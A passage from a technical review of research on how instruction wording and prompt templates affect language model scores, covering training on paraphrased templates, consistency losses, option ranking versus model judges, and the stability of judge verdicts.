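On BIG-bench Lite, the gap fell from 4.2 points to 2.2 for Flan-T5-3B and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca-7B, while scores on seen instructions barely changed. A prefix trained without the consistency term raised scores on new instructions by at most 0.3 points, so the extra parameters and paraphrases alone don't explain the gain. Fine-tuning the whole model on the paraphrases lowered its scores.

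The gains are modest, but they make it more likely that wording was part of the original problem, since the models could hardly have learned anything new about the tasks from the prefix. The evidence that the prefix worked by reducing internal distance is less convincing. The largest gain, 4.2 points on yes-or-no tasks, came with the largest reduction in distance, but on question answering, accuracy rose slightly while the distance increased.

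### Verifying that a template is unseen

A model can't have trained on an instruction written after its training ended, but it may have trained on a nearly identical one, because the ways to ask for the correct option are limited. If the developer has published the training data, an evaluator can search it for close matches.

It is still easy to misjudge how common a word is in the training templates. Suzuki and colleagues ran a second test with nouns that were unimportant in FLAN's templates, expecting them to have little effect. Most did, but "definitions" lowered Flan-UL2's BBH score by 19.4 points. The word appears only once in the original FLAN templates, which they had searched, but it is frequent in the updated collection, whose templates include the "Definition:" paragraphs that Sun and colleagues found.

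If a model's training data is secret, as it is for some commercial models, outsiders can't make this check or assemble a set of seen instructions. Sun and colleagues left out Llama 2-Chat because Meta had not released its tuning data, although anyone could download the model. An evaluator can still compare several new wordings, but this measures only template spread. If the scores agree, the model may handle new wording well, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar instructions.

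Sun and colleagues' 319 instructions have been public since 2023, and Gu, Zhao and colleagues also released their paraphrases, so any later model may have trained on them. Repeating either experiment on a current model would require new instructions and access to the model's training data.

Recent studies therefore tend to ask slightly different questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tests 34 mostly instruction-tuned models, including a proprietary one, on paraphrased versions of six benchmarks. The models are far more capable than Flan-T5, but the study can't show whether a drop in performance comes from unfamiliar wording, because it doesn't separate wording the models were trained on from wording they weren't.

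Other researchers train the models themselves. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) trains on 48 datasets and tests on 11 others, using templates from PromptSource, the public collection that T0's prompts came from. Its validation data has new items from the training tasks, written in the training templates. Its test data has new tasks with their own templates, so neither set presents a training task in new wording. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) also tests on separate datasets and reports the best, worst and average score across templates for each.

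*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* keeps the task fixed while changing the wording. This 2026 study fine-tuned 12 models, with a single template, to produce random values that follow a specified probability distribution. It then tested them on that template and three variations, which put the parameters in JSON, added an irrelevant sentence about the weather, or added a question. Each model's fine-tuned versions did better with their worst wording than the original did with its best. Their scores also varied less across wordings, although their smaller errors left less room for variation.

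These results show that a model trained on one template can use the same skill with other templates. But the variations were mild, since two of them only added words around the original prompt. The JSON version was the hardest for the smallest Qwen models. One fine-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B had an error of 1.10 with JSON, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 with the other wordings.

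## Experiments that control which templates a model is trained on

Sun and colleagues tested other teams' models, which differed in training tasks and methods as well as templates. Researchers who train their own models know exactly which templates each model has seen. They can also train two copies of a model on the same questions in different templates, so any performance gap between the copies must come from the templates or from chance. The T0 and FLAN teams used this design to vary the number of templates per dataset and got conflicting results. Later experiments also varied the style of the templates and how training combined them. Such experiments are expensive, so the trained models are small, with at most 11 billion parameters.

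### Paraphrasing a dataset written in one format

In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) had a language model write almost all of a training set. They showed it three examples from Super-NaturalInstructions at a time and asked for a fourth. From 15 human-written examples, they obtained 68,478 new ones, all in the same strict layout of an instruction followed by an input. They then had the model rephrase each instruction, usually twice, while keeping the inputs and outputs, which brought the total to 240,670 examples. The new versions were often shorter and less formal, and some put the input in the middle of a sentence.

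They tuned one copy of T5+LM, T0's base model, on 64,000 of the strict examples and another on the full set. Neither copy received solved examples in the test prompts. The scores below are out of 100, but the measure differs between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Untuned | Strict format only | With paraphrases | Change from paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 24.3 | 51.9 | 49.3 | −2.6 |
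| Six of T0's held-out datasets | 40.2 | 45.7 | 49.0 | +3.3 |
| BIG-bench Hard, original format | 0.0 | 16.0 | 28.1 | +12.1 |
| BIG-bench Hard, question-answering format | 0.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 | −0.1 |
| LMentry, a test of basic language skills | 20.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 | +8.7 |

Training on the paraphrases lowered the score only on the benchmark whose format the strict examples had copied, apart from a negligible drop on one version of BIG-bench Hard. Honovich and colleagues infer that the model trained without paraphrases relied on the copied format.

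The two BIG-bench Hard rows support this best, because they contain the same tasks. Without paraphrases, the model scored 13.5 points lower in the original format than in the question-answering format. With paraphrases, the gap was 1.3 points. The paraphrases seem to have helped the model use an existing ability in a format it had handled badly, since getting better at the tasks themselves should have raised the score in both formats. The benchmark counts only exact matches, so some of the gain may come from replies that better match the expected form.

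The paraphrased set is also almost four times as large. To control for this, the researchers trained on subsets of 250 to 64,000 examples, and the paraphrased data still did better on LMentry at equal size. They don't report this comparison for T0's datasets or BIG-bench Hard. Extra examples could explain part of those gains, but they would not easily explain why BIG-bench Hard improved in only one of its formats.

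### Learning what an answer looks like

In a sample of 200 strict examples, only 56.5% were fully correct, and many of the others had a wrong output. A model can evidently learn something useful from instructions paired with wrong answers. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested the extent of this by deliberately damaging the training prompts.

Researchers tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions. In one experiment, they cut each classification task's definition down to a list of the possible labels and removed the definitions of most other tasks. This model did about as well as one tuned on the full definitions. In another experiment, they kept the definitions but replaced the answer in each training prompt's solved example with a wrong one in the right format. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training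 items per task, but with 200, the model tuned on correct examples did slightly better.

The untuned model gave a valid label on 27% of classification items and got 12.8% of all items right. After tuning on one item per task, it gave a valid label 97% of the time and got 43% right. Picking valid labels at random scored 42.6%, so nearly all of the 30-point gain could come from learning the answer format, although the similar scores don't prove that the model was guessing. With 200 items per task, it got 52% right, which guessing can't explain.

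The damaged prompts still contained useful information about the task. Those with simplified definitions included two correct solved examples, from which a model could work out the task, and those with wrong examples included the full definition. Kung and Peng also used simplified definitions to test the models tuned on them, so their results provide little evidence about unseen templates.

Their test of T0 is more relevant because T0 had not been trained on Super-NaturalInstructions' format. T0 gave a valid label only 65% of the time and scored 34.0%, below random guessing. When the researchers restricted its output to valid labels, its score rose to 51.3%. The same restriction raised the score of their own model, which was tuned on ten items per task in the benchmark's format, only from 44.3% to 47.1%. This suggests that T0 was better than their model at choosing the right label, and that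 its low unrestricted score came from failing to write valid labels in an unfamiliar format.

### Agents trained on a single prompt

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained agents in two text-based environments. In BabyAI-Text, the agent moves around a grid using six commands. In TWC-Medium, it tidies a house by putting objects where they belong.

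Before each action, the agent reads a prompt with its goal, its surroundings, its possible actions and, where relevant, what it is carrying. The researchers wrote four versions of this prompt. The first lists the information line by line, the second changes the order, the third puts each part in tags and the fourth is continuous prose. The agent chooses among the possible actions according to their probabilities, so its choice is always valid. Unreadable replies therefore can't cause a drop in success, as they could with T0.

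These are success rates in percent in TWC-Medium for the two largest models, after reinforcement learning with only the line-by-line prompt:

| Model | Line by line (trained) | Reordered | Tagged | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7B | 93 | 89 | 84 | 74 |
| Llama, 7B | 90 | 72 | 75 | 79 |

Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting. Both models did worse with the prose version than with the line-by-line version, even though only the prose version has an introduction telling the agent to look for misplaced objects. But most of what the agents learned carried over to other prompts. Training on one prompt raised the average success rate of a 78-million-parameter Flan-T5 across all four prompts from 28% to 80%.

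An obvious remedy is to train on all four prompts. The researchers also tried a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's internal representations of the same situation in different prompts and pushes apart those of different situations. For a situation $s$ in prompts $i$ and $j$, and another situation $s'$, it has the form

$$C=\max\big(\lVert z_i(s)-z_j(s)\rVert^2-\lVert z_i(s)-z_i(s')\rVert^2+1,\;0\big)$$

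where $z$ is the representation. The loss falls to zero once the same situation in another prompt is closer than a different situation in the same prompt, by a margin of 1. The agent still took its actions using only the line-by-line prompt during training, but the contrastive loss used all four versions. To test both remedies, the researchers wrote a fifth prompt that neither agent had seen. Success rates in TWC-Medium, in percent, were:

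| Training | 78M, mean of four prompts | 78M, fifth prompt | 780M, mean of four prompts | 780M, fifth prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 80 | – | 83 | – |
| Four prompts | 88 | 77 | 87 | 80 |
| One prompt, with contrastive loss | 94 | 92 | 89 | 86 |

Agents trained on four prompts lost 7 to 11 points on the fifth, while agents trained with the contrastive loss lost 2 or 3. This is encouraging, but the test used only one new prompt, which reuses the introduction from the prose version. In BabyAI-Text, the 780M model did slightly better on the four prompts after training on all four (85%) than after training with the contrastive loss (82%).

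A model can learn to act well under several templates without representing them alike, so the internal measurements don't fully explain the results either. In the 78M model, the contrastive loss raised the average similarity between representations of the same situation in different prompts from 0.38 to 0.81. Training on four prompts left the similarity at 0.37, but success still improved.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reranker, a small model that sorts search results before a larger "reader" model answers from the best ones. The reward depended on the reader's answers under one template. On the HotpotQA benchmark, the trained reranker raised the reader's exact-match accuracy by 1.8 points with that template, and by 1.5 and 1.7 points with two new ones. But only the reader sees the template. The reranker,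 the model being trained, receives just the question and a document. The result therefore shows that the reranker's choice of documents wasn't tailored to one template, which is easier to achieve than reading new templates well.

### Mixing prompts during tuning

Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, used a much larger pool of prompts. They had ten language models write prompts for each task, partly from human examples and partly without any, and set aside about one in nine for testing. During tuning, they drew a prompt at random, used it for a fixed number of steps and then drew another. They compared this with tuning on a single prompt, using LLaMA3-8B and LoRA. The figures are averages over five reasoning and reading tests, on prompts kept out of training:

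| Tuning | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 8.4 |
| One human-written prompt | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| The prompt with the highest training accuracy | 80.3 | 3.6 |
| Changing prompts | 87.6 | 1.6 |

Tuning on one prompt narrowed the spread, and changing prompts narrowed it much further. A ceiling effect can't explain the further narrowing on Winogrande, where the two methods had similar means (78.2% and 82.1%) but the standard deviation fell from 8.0 points to 0.8.

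*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* compares different ways of mixing the same prompts during training, which *PAFT* does not. It uses four Llama and Qwen base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One schedule, like *PAFT*'s, keeps each batch of training items in a single template. Another puts all the versions of an item into the same batch, and a third shuffles everything. The thesis scores replies with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference answer. Shuffling had the highest mean score on three of the four models and beat the average of the single-template runs by 1.4 to 4.1 points on all four.

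These gains are smaller than *PAFT*'s, and the test was harder because both the tasks and their templates were new. The mixed runs took more training steps because each item appeared once per template. Early trials suggested that longer training didn't help, but the main comparison doesn't control for training length.

When Qwen3-8B was trained on only one template, the choice between two templates changed its mean score by 8.4 points. No template was consistently best across models. Training on more templates generally raised both the mean score and the score on the worst template, with diminishing returns on familiar tasks. However, Llama-3.2-1B did better on the new tasks when trained on two templates than on three, probably because the third was a poor one.

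### Training for the same answer

Mixing templates teaches a model the right answer under each one, but doesn't directly penalize it for answering the same item differently. Consistency training adds such a penalty, as Sun and colleagues did when they trained a soft prompt. The thesis tests a version called PPCL, which updates the model itself. For an item in $T$ templates, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{l<l'}\mathrm{JS}\big(\bar p_l\,\|\,\bar p_{l'}\big)$$

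where $\bar p_l$ is the model's average prediction over the answer tokens under template $l$, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. PPCL was the best method on every measure for Llama-3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on one template. A contrastive method was steadier, though simple mixing always matched or beat it. The success of the contrastive loss with agents may therefore not extend to ordinary instruction tuning.

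Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained for agreement without an answer key. Their model answers each item under all $V$ templates. If more than half of the answers agree, the majority answer $c_i$ becomes the training target for every template:

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log p\big(c_i\mid t_v(x_i)\big)$$

Training skips an item if there is no majority. Additional terms pull the less confident predictions towards the confident ones in the majority. On 11 datasets, the full method raised the mean F1 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by 8.9 points and reduced the standard deviation across templates by 3.3. The majority target alone raised mean F1 by 8.4 points and reduced the standard deviation by 3.1, so the additional terms contributed little.

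This approach works only if the majority is usually right. On the first round of ANLI, F1 rose from 39.2 to 58.4 and the standard deviation fell from 14.0 to 2.6. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement between templates rose from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

Agreement matters because total scores can conceal changes in individual answers. If one template gets the first half of a test right and another gets the second half right, both score 50% and the range is zero, although the result for every item depends on the template. The thesis measures this with

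$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{range of the templates' average scores}}{\text{average range of scores for one item}}$$

In this example $\rho$ is 1. It would be 0 if the same templates were best and worst for every item. The average across models and datasets was 0.54, so more than half of the variation in individual items cancelled out when the items were totalled.

According to the thesis, part of the problem comes from training itself. Each template produces a gradient, which gives the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two templates called for opposite changes to 57% of parameters. Five templates with random gradient directions would disagree on 94%, so the templates agreed far more than chance would predict.

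Prompt-TIES discards the smallest gradient values and then, for each parameter, averages only the gradients whose sign has the larger total. If three templates give +3, +2 and −4, the positive total is larger, so Prompt-TIES uses +2.5, the mean of +3 and +2, whereas the mean of all three is about +0.3. On the two small models, this roughly halved the variation in individual items compared with the other methods. It did little to narrow the gap between the best and worst templates, and it lost its advantage on the 8B models, which the thesis trained with LoRA.

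### Near-copies and new kinds of template

*PAFT* achieves an impressively low spread across its test prompts, but the same ten models wrote both the test and training prompts from the same instructions. Each task has hundreds of prompts, so many test prompts are probably similar to a training prompt. The result shows that training on varied prompts keeps a model's performance steady on similar new prompts for a task it has trained on.

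Hejabi and colleagues held some human-written templates out of training while using the same datasets. After training on the first five templates for ANLI and RTE, their model was more accurate and more consistent on the last five. The benefit generally grew with more training templates. On the third round of ANLI, however, the score dipped with ten templates and improved only with all 15, which include the five test templates. All the templates come from PromptSource, so they may share a style.

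In the thesis, mixed training also had a larger advantage on familiar tasks in their training templates than on new tasks in new templates. The thesis attributes much of the advantage to the model having seen the templates in training, though the change of task may also have contributed.

The best evidence that training on varied templates can help with a different kind of template is the 12-point gain on BIG-bench Hard in its original format. The paraphrases in *Unnatural Instructions* changed the position of the input and the style of the request, and were not written to match that benchmark. None of these studies trains on many templates of one kind, such as prose, and then tests on a kind deliberately left out of training, such as JSON. Such a test would show more directly how far the benefit extends.

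Models trained on varied templates still perform differently from one template to another. After the thesis's training, the gap between the best and worst templates, measured on generated text, averaged 34% of the mean score for Llama-3.1-8B and 57% for Llama-3.2-1B. When the thesis instead used option ranking on the same test datasets, the gap narrowed for every model, and most training methods were statistically tied on Qwen3-8B.

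## Scoring the same answers by different methods

A new template can lower a model's score without changing its answer, if it leads the model to reply in a form that the scoring rule scores incorrectly. Hua and colleagues argue that this explains much of the spread in scores across templates in earlier studies. They think current models mostly give the same answer whatever the template, and that rigid scoring rules miss it. Their average scores support this well, but individual answers change more often than the averages suggest.

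### Twelve templates and two kinds of scorer

The researchers tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o produced the templates by paraphrasing existing prompts. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers scored the open models by option ranking. They also had all seven models write out replies, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a model judge to compare each reply with the answer key.

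The two methods gave very different results for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. With option ranking, its accuracy ranged from 25% (chance) to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. One failing template among eleven good ones would give a standard deviation of only 18 points, so more than one template must have scored low. With the judge, Gemma 2's accuracy averaged 90.3%, and the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

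The paper also gives a range of 0.17, or 17 points, for Gemma 2's scores under the judge, which can't be right given their standard deviation. Twelve scores with standard deviation $s$ have the largest range when ten equal the mean and the other two lie equally far above and below it. That range is $s\sqrt{24}$, or about 2.4 points here. A range of 1.7 points would fit, so the decimal point may be in the wrong place.

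The wording of the templates may explain why option ranking did so badly. Five of the twelve tell the model to begin its reply with other words, such as "I have chosen option" or "The answer is". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I" or "The", so the label probabilities at that point are a poor guide to its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes this problem and a less obvious one, where the first token is a valid label but not the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". Four other templates number the options. Hua and colleagues report that changing letters to numbers completely reversed the order of the four open models on ARC-Challenge. They don't give Gemma 2's score on each template, so it isn't clear which feature lowered its score.

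They measured how well the order of the models held up by averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of templates:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Option ranking or fixed rules | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
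| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

(The paper's text gives 0.40 for NarrativeQA with fixed rules, which disagrees with its own table.)

The judge makes the models' order more stable wherever it was unstable before, but the last column overstates the improvement. On ARC-Challenge, the three commercial models all score above 93%, and the four open models score between 82% and 91%. Adding models from a clearly stronger group raises the correlation even if the order within the weaker group keeps changing. On GPQA, the correlation among the open models was only 0.50 even with the judge, so their order still depended considerably on the template.

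On MATH, the fixed rules gave scores as stable as the judge's. The program extracts the final answer from a marked place in the reply, simplifies it and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the key. On NarrativeQA, the program only counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half credit when the key is "50 years". Hua and colleagues conclude that carefully designed rules can be enough. That seems right, although MATH was also an easier test of such rules. Its prompts included solved examples, which show the form of the answer, and its templates differed mainly in short labels such as "Problem" and "Solution".

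Scoring with the judge also gave stable results for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, so newer models are not the reason for the stability. The standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and the mean rose from 37% to 56%.

### Changing only the scorer

When Hua and colleagues changed the scorer on the multiple-choice benchmarks, they also changed the model's output from probabilities to written replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) ran a cleaner test in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* by scoring the same replies again with a different rule.

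In one study, five small tuned models answered 500 ARC-Challenge questions in five prompts. One prompt told the model to think step by step and put the letter of its answer on the last line. But the scoring program looked for the letter at the start of the reply, where it usually found a word such as "Looking" or "First". Measured accuracy on this prompt was 72 to 88% lower than the average for the other four, and all five models scored below chance.

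The researchers repaired the scores in two ways. A new set of rules searched the saved replies for phrases such as "Final answer". Alternatively, they added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and had the model choose one of the four letters. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Model | Mean of the other four prompts | Reasoning prompt, original scorer | Search for the answer | Model adds a letter |
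|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

On average, searching the replies recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy, and having the model add a letter recovered 102.7%. The second figure can exceed 100% because some models did better with reasoning than on the other prompts. Searching changes only how the replies are scored, while adding a letter requires the model to generate another token. The search worked less well for Qwen-2.5-7B, which sometimes repeated a letter until it reached the length limit.

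This shows how much a scorer can distort results, but the mismatch was extreme, because the template asked for the answer at the end and the program looked for it at the beginning. An evaluator who read a few replies would notice. Smaller mismatches, which cause perhaps one reply in twenty to be scored wrongly, are harder to spot.

Across the other four prompts, each of ten tuned models' ARC-Challenge scores still varied by between 4.6 and 56.8 points. Karmakar and Chatterjee treat this variation as a measure of the models' robustness, but they used the original scorer for these prompts too, so the scorer may have caused part of it. Scores varied most for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Such models tend to write at length before answering, but replies to these prompts were limited to 32 tokens.

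### Prompts that don't state the task

A different explanation is that many experiments don't tell the model what to do. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten minimal prompts, which contain no instruction, with ten that state the task and list the possible answers. The tasks were judging film reviews (SST-2), sorting news articles into four topics (AG News) and answering MMLU questions. They tested three LLaMA models, each in a base and a tuned version, and scored every model in two ways, by option ranking and by searching the written reply for exactly one of the possible answers.

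These are some of the results with option ranking, as mean accuracy in percent with the standard deviation across prompts in parentheses:

| Model | Task | Minimal prompts | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | SST-2 | 69.2 (7.3) | 85.4 (4.3) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | MMLU | 43.6 (14.4) | 57.0 (0.6) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, tuned | MMLU | 51.2 (20.7) | 68.9 (0.7) |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, base | SST-2 | 82.6 (5.1) | 77.6 (11.9) |
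| LLaMA-2-13B, base | AG News | 60.5 (7.6) | 49.4 (3.8) |

On MMLU, stating the task nearly eliminated the spread. Results were mixed on the other two tasks, where full instructions sometimes lowered the mean or widened the spread. Solved examples helped more consistently. Adding two examples for each possible answer to minimal prompts raised the tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B's score on SST-2 from 84.8% to 95.1% and reduced its standard deviation from 4.0 points to 0.4.

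Pecher and colleagues found that with minimal prompts, models often gave the possible answers probabilities of only 0.001% to 0.1%. They suggest that option ranking then chooses an answer more or less at random. This seems too strong, because even small probabilities can carry useful information. On SST-2, LLaMA-3.2-3B gave "positive" and "negative" average probabilities of about 0.4% each and still got 82.6% right.

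They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. With either kind of prompt, the middle layers usually contained enough information to classify the texts well, and the classifiers' accuracy dropped in the final layers. This fits the idea that much of the trouble arises when the model produces its output. It doesn't prove that the model had worked out the answer, because a classifier trained on labelled examples can pick up information the model doesn't use.

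Missing instructions can't explain all of the earlier results. Pecher and colleagues list FormatSpread among the studies with underspecified prompts, but its prompts contained an instruction and at least one solved example.

### Stable averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues had three students check part of the judge's work. The students marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates, as right or wrong. The judge's marks usually matched those of the majority of the students. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92 overall and 0.67 on NarrativeQA.

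The same marks show how often the template changed the result for a single question. All 12 templates gave the same result on 86% of ARC-Challenge questions, 80% on OpenbookQA, 68% on MATH, 66% on NarrativeQA and 52% on GPQA. The figure for the six benchmarks together was 73%. Hua and colleagues call these rates high and see them as evidence that templates have minimal effect. But on almost half of the GPQA questions, the template changed whether Gemma 2 got the answer right. People marked these replies, so a rigid scorer can't have caused the differences.

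The highest rate, 88% on SimpleQA, is less reassuring than it looks, because a question that a model gets wrong all 12 times counts as full agreement. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and the model used here, GPT-4.1-mini, answered only 15.7% of its questions correctly in *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

However, agreement across all 12 templates is a strict standard. If each template independently had a 95% chance of giving a question's usual result, all 12 would agree on only 54% of questions. The GPQA figure could therefore occur even if each template had a fairly small chance of changing a question's result.

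Many answers can change while the average hardly moves. Let $p_i$ be the share of templates under which the model gets item $i$ right. If the changes are independent across the $N$ items, the standard deviation of the score across templates is

$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Suppose a test has 1,172 items, as ARC-Challenge does, and the results on 14% of them change with the template, as in the students' sample. Even if each of those items had a 50% chance of being answered correctly, the standard deviation of the score would be only 0.55 points. Gemma 2's measured standard deviation was 0.5, so its stable average is what one would expect if the template affected about one question in seven and the gains and losses cancelled out.

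Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworded the questions instead of the template. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points, but a model's results conflicted across wordings on up to 47% of questions. For GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics, taking the most common result across wordings changed accuracy by only 0.4 points, but results conflicted on 15% of questions. Some of the highest conflict rates come from factual benchmarks with a third category for declining to answer, where a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a conflict although the score stays the same.

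Some answers would also change if the evaluator repeated the same prompt. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that changing the order of the options altered closed models' answers about as often as asking again in the same order. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answers more often when the order changed. A study that doesn't measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated can therefore count random changes as effects of the template. Hua and colleagues always took the most probable token, which removes most of this randomness, but they report no repeat runs.

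In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question. They sampled 20 replies to each question with the words and 20 without, then subtracted the change that sampling alone would produce. On GPQA, GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose by 0.6 points, while its chance of getting a given question right changed by an average of 4.9 points, up or down. On the tenth of questions that suffered most, that chance fell by 12.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 53.2 points for Mistral-Large-3. Irrelevant text is not a template, but the experiment shows that recent models' average accuracy can also stay stable while their answers to individual questions change.

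A model that is very accurate under two prompts can have different results on only a few questions. If it scores 98% under both, the results can differ on at most 4% of the questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models scored 97 to 99% on the American law school admission test whether they had no added prompt, an expert persona or a restricted answer format. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, every pair of conditions was equivalent to within two points. The study couldn't establish this for any of the small models.

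Average accuracy is enough to compare two models on a large test, but a doctor who asks one question needs that answer to be stable, and accuracy is a poor guide to stability. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that prompts with similar accuracy on medical records could differ greatly in how often a paraphrase changed the answer.

### Whether a person or a program reads the answer

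Option ranking and a model judge measure different abilities, because the judge scores the whole reply, including any reasoning before the answer, and doesn't penalize an answer for being in the wrong form. For a tuned model that people use through a chat window, scoring with a judge is closer to actual use.

All the models in Hua and colleagues' study were tuned, and base models are harder to score. With Pecher and colleagues' minimal prompts, the base LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 69.2% on SST-2 by option ranking and 4.1% when a program searched its replies for an answer. The models often wrote more text about the film instead of classifying the review, and a judge couldn't give credit for that. Option ranking can detect an ability that the model doesn't yet show in its writing.

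Having the model write its answer does not by itself reduce the spread. With full instructions, the same base model's standard deviation on SST-2 was 4.3 points by option ranking and 21.3 points when the program searched the replies. The judge's scores seem to be stable because it tolerates different wordings.

That tolerance can also hide a problem. Suppose a company's program accepts only a single letter. If a model writes "iron" instead of "B", a judge marks it correct but the program fails. For this company, a template that produces letters the program can read is better, and strict matching gives the more relevant score. Whether a program can read a reply can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked models to rate their confidence in their answers. With one version of the task prompt, their program could extract a number from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's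 replies on SST-2. With three other versions, it succeeded on 29 to 100% of the model's replies, depending on the version and the benchmark.

An evaluator can report both kinds of score. For multiple-choice questions, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) applies fixed rules first and sends a judge only the replies those rules can't read. It records which method decided each item, so readers can see how many correct answers needed the judge. It leaves out replies that neither method can resolve, which could inflate the score of a model that often produces them. A company whose program accepts only strictly formatted answers would need to count those replies as failures.

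### How stable the judges are

A judge's verdicts may depend on the wording of its own prompt. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, raise this in direct reply to Hua and colleagues. They tested 25 judges on 880 items and gave each judge two instructions with the same meaning, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated each instruction unchanged, to see how often a judge disagreed with itself. The effect of rewording is

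$$\Delta=P(\text{same verdict after rewording})-P(\text{same verdict after repeating})$$

Averaged over the judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks:

| Task | Loss of agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

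These averages leave out cases where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, since it had little agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a loss of more than two points as meaningful. After they allowed for similarities between judges from the same company, only the losses on the first two tasks were clearly above this threshold. Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, where a small shift changes the verdict. When they reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. None of the judges was an OpenAI model.

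*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a larger effect from a much smaller test. Two OpenAI models chose the better of two responses to each of ten questions, making each choice 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority choice changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question, or 25%. With only ten questions, the true rate could easily be 10% or 45%. Yagubyan also chose pairs of responses that were close in quality, so some majorities might have changed in a second run of the same prompt. In a set of 29 questions, an average of 13.6% of repeated verdicts differed from the majority at the default randomness setting. At the lowest setting, the rates were 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

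Neither study tests the task that Hua and colleagues gave their judge. That judge had the correct answer and only had to decide whether a reply matched it, which is easier than rating a summary or choosing between two good responses. *PANINI-DR* (2026), which tests systems that search for answers, used a second OpenAI model to regrade 750 saved answers, and only one verdict changed. Both models used the same prompt, so the test doesn't show how a new wording would affect the verdicts. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), where judges grade models' use of software tools, small changes to a judge's prompt could shift its measured alignment by 1 to 5 points.

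Hua and colleagues used the same judge prompt for all 12 templates of a benchmark. A different judge prompt might raise or lower all the scores together, which would barely change the spread across templates but would make results from two laboratories harder to compare. Changing the judge model did affect the spread in one case. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own replies and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The two judges gave almost the same results for the other six models.

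### Which earlier results depend on the scorer

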